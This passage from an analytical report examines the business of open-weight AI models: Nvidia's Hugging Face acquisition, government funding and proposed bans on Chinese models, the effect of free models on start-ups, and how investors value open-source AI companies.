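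Developers had more reason to worry, because they use the site in large part for its neutrality. Hugging Face supports processors from Nvidia's competitors, and three of those competitors, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, invested in its 2023 funding round. They will get part of the purchase price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Salesforce, which led the 2023 round, had reportedly wanted to buy Hugging Face.

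Huang and Nvidia promised that Hugging Face will stay open to everyone, let people upload and download whatever models they choose, keep supporting other companies' processors, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's. According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises, the first three are in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator but the fourth is not. Huang made that one on X and on Nvidia's blog.

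Putting a promise in a filing makes it more serious, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements, but it gives developers no right to enforce the promise. Nvidia could also keep all four promises and still favour its own products, for example by making models easier to start on its processors.

Huang resigned on 11 November after a personal scandal. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called it a sad day and promised to fight harder than ever for open-source AI. On 17 November Kress, now the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia still supported open models and planned to expand Hugging Face, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

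### Public and charitable money

China supports open models as part of its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. RedMonk points to the $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund as one way the state helps companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. If the fund divided its money equally among those four over five years, each would get $400 million a year, about two-thirds of what Z.ai now spends on research. Private investors have put in similar sums. Z.ai's share sale in July raised about $4 billion, half the size of the fund.

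Some critics accuse China of dumping, or selling goods abroad below cost to ruin foreign competitors. RedMonk thinks the charge fits open weights no better than it fits open-source software. Z.ai's hosting margin also complicates the charge, because it is positive but too small to pay for the company's research.

European governments pay for models on a much smaller scale. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, the Swiss model that Mozilla praises, in September 2025. They trained it on a public supercomputer, and its largest version has 70 billion parameters. The European Union is putting about €20 million into OpenEuroLLM, a €37 million project to train open models for European languages. These projects aim to serve many languages and let outsiders inspect everything, rather than to outperform Kimi or Claude.

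The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, makes the fully open OLMo models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised it $75 million, and Nvidia added $77 million in support. Together that comes to about $30 million a year over five years, roughly a twentieth of Z.ai's research spending. A non-profit doesn't need an exit, but it has to compete for researchers with companies that pay far more. Lambert, one of its best-known researchers, published an essay, *Farewell Ai2*, in June 2026, according to the listing at Play Podcasts (2026).

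Even the institute, the best-known American non-profit in the field, depends partly on funding from Nvidia, which sells processors.

### Could a ban on Chinese models be a moat?

Governments can also help domestic developers by keeping out foreign competitors. In July 2026, the White House raised the possibility of banning Chinese models, which would have done this. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American labs lobbying to shut those models out, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models.

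A trade association of small start-ups objected within two days. On 24 July Huang published an open letter against restricting open models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that 25 companies had signed it, including Microsoft and Palantir. RedMonk counted 235 signatories by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI had signed a day late, and Anthropic had not signed.

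Most of the signatories had something to sell alongside free models. The blogger Vonng listed what each stood to gain. Microsoft earns money by hosting other companies' models, IBM and Dell install them for customers, and venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in start-ups that can't afford the best closed models. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what would be best for anyone else, though its arguments could still be right.

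Washington had decided against a ban by September, according to Mozilla. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees revived the idea in a narrower form. Their report called the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

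A full ban on Chinese models would remove strong competitors. American companies sent those models more than half of their text tokens on OpenRouter in July, and that work would have to go elsewhere. Much of it would probably go to closed models or to the free models of large companies. Kress said in November that Nemotron was the most widely used American open model on OpenRouter. A small American developer might gain some customers too, but other hosts could still offer the same weights at a lower price.

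The narrower proposal might help small developers more. Government contractors would have to care where a model came from, as Mistral's European customers do, and might pay for a domestic supplier that could vouch for its model. Either kind of protection would last only as long as the policy, which a trade deal or a new administration could reverse. A venture fund that expects to hold its shares for ten years has good reason to place less value on that protection.

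Nvidia opposed the ban although it would have removed Nemotron's strongest open competitors. That makes sense for a processor company, which gains more from cheap models in general than from the popularity of its own. The ban would also have hurt Hugging Face, because Chinese models accounted for 41% of its downloads, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. When Nvidia announced the purchase, it warned investors that government limits on open-source AI and Chinese models could hurt the business.

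### What free models do to start-ups

Free models from large companies limit what a start-up can charge for its own. Suppose hosts charge $1.00 per million text tokens to run a free model, and a start-up's better model is worth an extra $0.30 to customers. The start-up can charge at most $1.30. If it publishes its weights, other hosts will compete for the $0.30 too. Each new Nemotron or Qwen reduces that premium, and its sponsor doesn't need to earn back the cost of training.

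Start-ups that sell something else, such as Harvey, benefit from the same models. Nvidia also publishes more than 250 datasets, which a small developer can use to train or adapt a model. The developer's competitors can use them too, so the datasets lower costs for everyone without giving any one start-up an advantage.

Nvidia gives away models that compete with those of American start-ups training their own open models, and it also invests in some of those start-ups. When Jensen Huang left, Nvidia was discussing an investment in Thinking Machines Lab and a possible partnership with Reflection AI, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A venture capitalist who had invested alongside Nvidia told the newspaper that a less generous Nvidia could lead to "a much more concentrated world of model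 providers".

Kress has promised investors that Nvidia will be "disciplined in how we commit capital", according to AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026). That could mean fewer investments in start-ups. It could also mean less money for Nemotron, which would weaken one of the start-ups' competitors, but the Chinese models would still be free to download.

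## How do investors judge open-source AI companies, and what have they backed?

Nvidia can give models away because it earns its money from processors. A start-up that trains open models has to persuade investors to pay for each new one, even though Nemotron, Qwen and DeepSeek are already free to download. Investors want to know how many people use the start-up's models and how much of that use it can turn into profit.

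### From popularity to profit

In a 2019 essay, Peter Levine and Jennifer Li of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz described three stages of an open-source company. It attracts a community of developers, then many users, and finally paying customers. Investors can follow the first stage on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. GitHub shows how many people have contributed to a project and how many have given it a "star", which is much like a "like" on social media. Downloads measure the second stage and revenue the third.

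Open Core Ventures (2023), a firm that starts companies around existing open-source projects, cites a median of 24.5 contributors among open-source start-ups raising a seed round, usually a company's first funding from professional investors. Contributor counts don't suit AI models, which have few outside contributors. The nearest equivalents are a model's downloads from Hugging Face and the number of models others have derived from it.

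Popularity is only one of the things that determine what a developer earns. Its yearly gross profit from hosted access is:

gross profit = users × share who pay × spending per payer × developer's share of hosting × gross margin

Suppose a million people use a model and 2% of them each pay $2,000 a year for hosted access. Those customers spend $40 million a year in total, whichever companies host the model.

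| | Users | Developer's share of hosting | Gross margin | Developer's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 1 million | 25% | 25% | $2.5m |
| Open model with twice the users | 2 million | 25% | 25% | $5m |
| Closed model | 1 million | 100% | 50% | $20m |

The open developer's figures are close to those of Z.ai, which handled about a quarter of GLM-5's text tokens on OpenRouter and had a hosting margin of 24.6%. The closed developer's margin is an assumption. With these numbers, an open model needs eight times as many users to earn as much as a closed one. Free weights might attract that many, but an investor who looks only at user numbers would miss the developer's share of usage and its margin.

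Investors also ask what the developer keeps private, because that affects how long it can keep its share and margin. The founders of Reflection AI, an American start-up, said in October 2025 that they would publish their models' weights but keep most of their training data and methods private. Arcee AI, another American developer, releases its weights under the Apache licence and promises customers "no lock-in and no forced upgrades". That is a good reason to buy from Arcee, but in Helmer's terms, Arcee is promising not to create switching costs.

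### What stars are worth

Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, surveyed 791 developers, and three out of four said they considered a project's stars before using it or contributing to it. But stars may not affect what developers actually do. In an experiment, researchers added stars to software packages on GitHub and found no effect on downloads (*Social Proof is in the Pudding*, 2026).

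GitHub stars can also be bought. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and groups of at least 50 accounts that starred many of the same projects within short periods. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that appeared to have run a campaign to collect them.

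Suspected fake-star campaigns on GitHub peaked in July 2024, when 16.7% of projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had one. GitHub or the projects' owners have since deleted about 90% of the suspected projects, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests the detection method mostly finds real abuse. Many of the deleted projects probably spread malicious software. Among the surviving projects that the researchers sorted by hand, AI was the largest category after spam, at 16.6%, and included many start-ups' products.

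Some start-ups buy GitHub stars because venture investors look at them, according to earlier reports that He, Kapravelos and colleagues cite. Fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability, so an investor who checks the star count only on the day of the pitch is the easiest to fool. In DataTalks.Club's *Early-Stage Investing in Open Source Developer Tools*, Bela Wiertz, who invests in young open-source companies for a German family office, explains how investors go beyond counting stars by screening GitHub projects and interviewing developers.

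Download counts can overstate how many users a model has, because a server may download the model again each time it restarts.

### Does open-source activity attract investment?

The best evidence comes from software start-ups. Conti, Peukert and Roche (2025), in *Beefing IT Up for Your Investor?*, linked data on 160,065 American start-ups to their GitHub activity. They matched start-ups that used GitHub with similar ones that did not, and compared how each group's chances of funding changed over time. Early-stage start-ups became substantially more likely to receive funding after they began to engage with open-source communities.

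The increase was smaller for companies that used GitHub only for internal development. It was larger for companies with novel technology and smaller for those in highly competitive markets. Conti and colleagues think the main benefit may be outside knowledge, which helps a young company build a working product. Their result for competitive markets is discouraging for developers of open models, who compete with one another, with closed developers and with Nvidia.

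An earlier version of the study, Roche (2021), followed start-ups through their first funding round. Their GitHub activity increased in the twelve months before the round and declined in the twelve months after. Venture capitalists and well-known investors responded most to this activity. Founders may have been trying to impress investors, as the study's title suggests, but they may also have been finishing a product they needed in order to raise money. Companies that moved their work to private projects after the round would show the same pattern.

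*Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025) looks at exits instead of funding. It compares 3,993 American software start-ups that had public projects on GitHub with 38,228 that did not, all dating from 2002 to 2018.

| Group | Estimated rise in the likelihood of an exit |
|---|---|
| All companies | 8.5 percentage points |
| Companies founded from 2010 to 2016 | 10.6 percentage points |
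| Companies that never had a patent | 8.6 percentage points |

The first estimate compares each company with its own past, which removes the effect of anything constant, such as the founders' talent. But it doesn't remove the effect of changes that coincided with the open-source work, such as a large investment that paid for both that work and the growth that led to the exit. A start-up also had to survive long enough to publish something on GitHub, whereas the comparison group can include companies that failed very young. That would make open-source activity look more useful than it is.

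The study also finds that the benefit was larger for companies that applied for more patents, and suggests that start-ups do best when they share some technology and protect the rest. It counts any public project as open-source activity, so a company that published a few programming tools and kept its main product secret would qualify. The results therefore give open-source AI companies much more support for selective openness than for publishing their most expensive asset.

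The most favorable figures come from groups with a commercial interest in promoting open source. The Linux Foundation (2025) worked with a trade group for open-source start-ups and the European venture fund Serena on a report covering more than 800 venture-backed companies. It found that the median open-source company was worth $1.3 billion when it went public, compared with $171 million for closed-source peers. In acquisitions, the medians were $482 million and $34 million.

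These figures cover only companies that reached an exit, and just 12% of the open-source companies did. About 90% of them sell infrastructure software, so part of the gap may come from the industry rather than openness. Even the $1.3 billion median would be small for a large fund. A 10% stake would return $130 million, about a ninth of what the hypothetical $400 million fund needs.

The Linux Foundation's *The Data Is In* calls community the "ultimate moat" for open-source companies. It found that companies whose projects had more contributors tended to have higher valuations. But it also found that the number of contributors rose by an average of 27% after a funding round, so the connection may exist partly because funding attracts contributors.

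### Where investors disagree

"Every tier-one VC pretty much said no," Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told The Wall Street Journal, referring to the most prestigious venture firms, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026). The article also lists Reflection AI and Poolside among the American companies betting on open models while venture firms show little interest. Jason Warner, one of Poolside's chief executives, sees "a vast, vast degree of want" for a top American open model.

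Michael Dempsey, who runs the venture firm Compound, questioned in his essay whether open developers would win at scale, and his reasons fit the refusals. Developers could start with open models and later close them, or run a marketplace and take a share of each sale, but he thought both looked like a "losing battle" against much larger companies. He also predicted that developers who fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic would turn to custom models for businesses to justify valuations in the billions. Several of the companies that raised money in 2025 and 2026 now sell something of this kind.

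Dempsey argues that brand is becoming a more important moat for all AI companies. In Helmer's sense, a brand lets a company charge more than its rivals for the same product. Hosted open models are a good test of this because every host can sell the same model. DeepSeek seems to lack such a brand, since customers pay other hosts more for its V4 Pro model. Mistral, with its European customers, better supports Dempsey's argument.

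In *Moats are for castles* (2026), SignalFire, a venture firm that invests in early-stage AI companies, says that asking new founders about their moat produces "artificial theater". Founders present a standard slide about private data and customised models, although most young companies have no real moat yet. SignalFire would rather know whether a company's type of product will still exist in ten years. It expects computing infrastructure, tools for testing AI systems and exclusive data to last, but expects products that make up for a current model's weaknesses to disappear.

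SignalFire suggests asking whether a company's product would become more or less valuable if models improved dramatically tomorrow. A company that hosts models would benefit because it could offer the better model, but a developer whose own model had become second-best would not. The answer is less clear for companies that sell customisation. SignalFire says the advantages of customising a model tend to fade as base models improve, but customers may then pay to customise the new model.

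This argument is convenient for a firm that has to invest before moats exist. It is also easier to accept when a company needs a few million dollars than when it needs hundreds of millions to train a model before it has customers.

Other investors see openness mainly as a cheap way to win users. Runa Capital, an early investor in the web-server company Nginx, regularly ranks open-source start-ups by how quickly they gain GitHub stars. Heavybit, which invests in companies that sell to developers, says in *How to Successfully Invest in Open-Source Startups* that openness can win users because people who buy infrastructure expect to try it fully and without risk before they talk to a salesperson. But it also says that an open-source company may be harder to build than a closed one, because the founders must also satisfy the community.

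*Open Source Generative AI* (2025), by Activant Capital, another venture investor, predicts that open models will do well, but not that their developers will profit most. It argues that businesses will combine several smaller open models and that a growing share of the money will go to the infrastructure that connects and runs them. The valuations of Fireworks and Baseten are consistent with this prediction.

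Andreessen Horowitz has the widest range of investments. Besides Harvey, it has invested in Mistral, owns shares in OpenAI, and led the first round of Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded in 2025. The firm can therefore support open models publicly without depending on any one of them to succeed.

### What they have paid for

The table lists funding rounds in private companies and the two share listings in Hong Kong. Investors quote a company's valuation with or without the money it is raising, and the valuations here include that money.

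| Company | Date | Money raised | Valuation | Revenue | What it was selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poolside | October 2024 | $500m | $3bn | Not published | Coding models that large organisations run on their own systems |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2bn | $12bn | No product yet | A plan; since October 2025, a service for customising open models |
| Mistral | September 2025 | €1.7bn | €11.7bn, about $13.7bn | Over $400m annualised in February 2026 | Hosted models and models installed for customers |
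| Reflection AI | October 2025 | $2bn | $8bn | Not published | A plan to build leading American open-weight models |
| Moonshot | December 2025 | $500m | $4.3bn, according to press reports | Not published | Subscriptions and hosted access to Kimi |
| Z.ai | January 2026 (listing) | About $560m | About $6.6bn | About $103m in 2025 | Installed models, with hosting growing quickly |
| MiniMax | January 2026 (listing) | About $620m | About $6.5bn | $79m in 2025 | Consumer apps and hosted access |
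| River AI | August 2026 | $1.1bn | Not disclosed | Not published | A service for customising open models |
| Arcee AI | September 2026 | At least $150m | At least $1.15bn | Not published | Open-weight models and related products for businesses |

The older prices are a poor guide to what these companies are worth now. Moonshot's, for example, was set more than six months before the company launched Kimi K3.

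Arcee began by adapting other companies' models. It raised $5.5 million in January 2024 and $24 million that July. VentureBeat's *Small Language Models Rising as Arcee AI lands $24M Series A* (2024) described the launch that month of its hosted service for small models. *Arcee AI Raises Strategic Round Led by Prosperity7 and M12* (McQuade, 2025) reports that Arcee raised more in July 2025 from investors including Samsung and Microsoft's venture arm, M12.

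McQuade then decided to train models from scratch, because Meta's retreat from open weights had left a gap. Garfinkle (2026), in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*, reports that the company had $30 million in the bank and committed 65% to 70% of it. It trained four models, the largest of which, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters. The $20 million covers salaries, data and operations as well as computing power, according to Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*.

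Arcee's low spending is impressive, and McQuade presents efficiency as the company's main strength, but a rival would have to spend only roughly as much to do the same. In the earlier example of scale economies, the leader's margin was 30% with a fixed cost of $100 million, and it falls to 6% if the fixed cost is $20 million. Arcee's advantage would therefore have to be process power, and one year of successful models is encouraging but early evidence of that.

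Arcee's new investors may also help it find customers. Vista Equity Partners, one of the three firms that led the September round, buys and runs business-software companies, and Arcee will work extensively with the companies Vista owns. Emergence Capital, another of the three, had already led the July 2024 round. Other investors include Microsoft's M12, Hitachi and the IT company Wipro. The round is consistent with McQuade's complaint about venture firms, since much of the money seems to have come from existing backers and from companies with other reasons to invest.

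River AI raised far more money much earlier in its life. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, founded it in April 2026, and it had raised $1.1 billion by August (Stanciuc, 2026, *River AI raised $1.1bn*). River lets customers adapt open-weight models and train them by rewarding good answers, while it runs the processors. It charges by the token, so customers don't pay for idle machines. River says a complex training run takes 15 to 20 minutes, but nobody outside the company has tested this.

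General Catalyst, which co-led the round, describes the investment partly as a matter of national interest. Its chief executive, Hemant Taneja, said American leadership in AI "urgently requires leadership in open weight models". The firm has also invested in Mistral and Anthropic, so it gains from closed models too. River doesn't train the base models it adapts, and Together AI and Thinking Machines sell similar services. River's investors are paying mainly for its team, since they have little else to judge in a four-month-old company.

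Prime Intellect, which first became known for training models on scattered computers, has raised $130 million in a round led by Radical Ventures. The venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell, three companies that sell AI hardware, also took part.

Strategic investors such as Nvidia and ASML can accept prices that an ordinary fund might refuse. If a start-up spent an entire Nvidia investment on Nvidia processors, about three-quarters of the money would return to Nvidia as gross profit. In practice much of it would go to cloud companies and staff, but Nvidia still effectively pays less for its shares than an investor that sells nothing to the start-up. Nvidia led Reflection's $2 billion round, and ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, supplied €1.3 billion of Mistral's €1.7 billion round. The valuations in those rounds are therefore weaker evidence of what a purely financial investor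 would pay.

### Which revenue to use

Investors often compare companies by dividing price by yearly revenue. The result depends heavily on which revenue figure they use. The table below keeps the prices of Z.ai and MiniMax fixed at their listing values and changes only the revenue.

| Revenue used | Z.ai revenue | Price ÷ revenue | MiniMax revenue | Price ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $103m | 64 | $79m | 82 |
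| First half of 2026, doubled | $284m | 23 | $233m | 28 |
| Annualised revenue, August 2026 | $1.6bn | 4 | $0.8bn | 8 |

Z.ai's listing price in January valued it at 64 times the previous year's revenue, but only about four times the annualised revenue it reached seven months later, so the price looks cheap in hindsight. Mistral's price was about 34 times its annualised revenue in February 2026, but investors agreed that price five months earlier, when revenue was probably lower, so the true multiple was probably higher. Fireworks' multiple of 17.5 is lower than both companies' 2025 multiples, partly because it is based on annualised revenue.

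The same problem distorts comparisons between companies. At the end of August 2026, Z.ai's market value was 4.6 times MiniMax's, although its revenue in the first half of the year was only 1.2 times as large. Huxiu attributes the difference largely to investors' belief that Z.ai has better models and that better models will bring in more business.

| Basis of comparison | Z.ai's figure ÷ MiniMax's | Z.ai's price multiple ÷ MiniMax's |
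|---|---|---|
| First-half revenue | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| First-half gross profit | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| August annualised revenue, as each company reported it | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| August annualised revenue, both from one week's sales | At least 2.5 | At most 1.8 |

The last row is the fairest comparison of current sales because it uses the same method for both companies. On that basis, Z.ai's apparent premium shrinks by more than half. If each company also kept its first-half gross margin, Z.ai's gross profit would be about 3.7 times MiniMax's, and investors would be paying only about 25% more for each dollar of it. Faster growth and a better margin explain most of the gap, so little of it can reflect a belief that Z.ai has a stronger moat, unless investors see its growth as a sign of one.

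### Moat or expected growth

A high price can reflect a large expected business, a durable one, or both. The earlier example of two companies with the same revenue helps separate size from durability. The one with a 25% profit margin was worth 6.25 times its revenue, and the one with a 3% margin only 0.75 times. The next table shows how much yearly revenue each company would eventually need to be worth what investors have already paid.

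| Company | Valuation | Revenue needed with a 25% profit margin | Revenue needed with a 3% profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee AI | $1.15bn | $0.18bn | $1.5bn |
| Z.ai, at its listing price | $6.6bn | $1.1bn | $8.8bn |
| Reflection AI | $8bn | $1.3bn | $10.7bn |
| Thinking Machines | $12bn | $1.9bn | $16bn |
| Mistral | $13.7bn | $2.2bn | $18.3bn |

Without a moat, Mistral would need over 45 times its February revenue just to justify its 2025 price. To triple an investor's money, it would need three times as much revenue as that, and more if it sells new shares along the way. Only enormous growth can make up for a thin margin, and in a market with many hosts a company usually grows by charging less.

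Z.ai's annualised revenue had already passed $1.1 billion by August, but it was still making a loss, so the 25% profit margin remains a hope. As with the independent hosts, its growth during a shortage of computing capacity is weak evidence of what it can charge later.

Investors may also be counting on a buyer with strategic reasons to pay more than a company's finances justify. Nvidia agreed to pay far more for Hugging Face than the company's revenue would normally support, and SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which was losing money on each sale. A start-up with a respected research team might attract a similar offer. Such a sale can earn investors an excellent return even if the company never had a moat, but it's hard to plan for because it depends on a few very large companies wanting the same thing at the right time.

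Stock-market prices are also an imperfect guide because early investors and staff often agree not to sell their shares for a fixed period after a listing, so the price depends on the few shares that people can trade. When some of those restrictions ended in July, Z.ai's shares rose 13% on the first day and then fell sharply, while MiniMax's fell 18% on the first day, according to Huxiu. Restrictions on about 40% of the shares that Z.ai's original investors hold, and on the shares that MiniMax's main insiders hold, end in January 2027.

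### The larger bet on closed models

Venture funds have invested far less in open-source AI than in closed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of all venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*.

The Axios article, published about two weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, argues that venture firms have promised their own backers large cash returns from these few companies after several years of small payouts. Those returns depend on OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares at very high prices. Cheap open models threaten those prices by giving customers an alternative, and the American technology industry had suddenly become enthusiastic about them. Axios warns that the backers might lose patience even if the investments turn out to be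 good but not exceptional.

A hypothetical example shows why "merely good" could be a problem. Suppose a $1 billion fund puts $400 million into closed developers and only breaks even on the remaining $600 million.

| Return on the closed developers | Money from closed developers | Money from everything else | Fund's total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $2.0bn | $0.6bn | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | $0.8bn | $0.6bn | 1.4 times |

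The second fund has doubled its money on its biggest investment, but its overall return is still close to the 1.33 times that Carta found for the median 2019 fund.

Buying shares in open developers is a poor way to insure against this. If the fund moved $50 million from its other investments into an open developer, that stake would have to return 25 times its cost to raise the fund's total return from 1.4 times back to 2.6 times. PitchBook's analyst estimated that fewer than 5% of investments return even 20 times. The low prices that hurt Anthropic would also limit what the open developer could earn. Shares in a company that buys AI, such as Harvey, would probably work better, because its costs fall when good open models are cheap. That may be one reason Andreessen Horowitz and other large firms own shares in both closed developers and companies that use open models.

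Some investors might also have refused McQuade because they held large stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic and were reluctant to back a competitor to their most valuable holding. But General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz have both backed open and closed developers, so any such reluctance is not universal. A simpler explanation is that investors doubted whether an open developer could earn a profit.

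Axios also cites SpaceX, whose shares had fallen 15% below their IPO price. This is weak evidence about AI developers because SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites.

The article includes the best counterargument to its own warning. When DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, the author suggested it could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on closed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic then released much better models and greatly increased their revenue. The author concedes that readers are entitled to discount the new warning too. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter but at a slower rate, which supports both sides.

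Open-source start-ups would not necessarily benefit if the warning came true this time. Venture firms raise new funds largely based on the cash that their earlier funds have paid out. If OpenAI and Anthropic listed at disappointing prices, venture firms would have less money to invest in all start-ups, including developers like Arcee that need it to train their next model.
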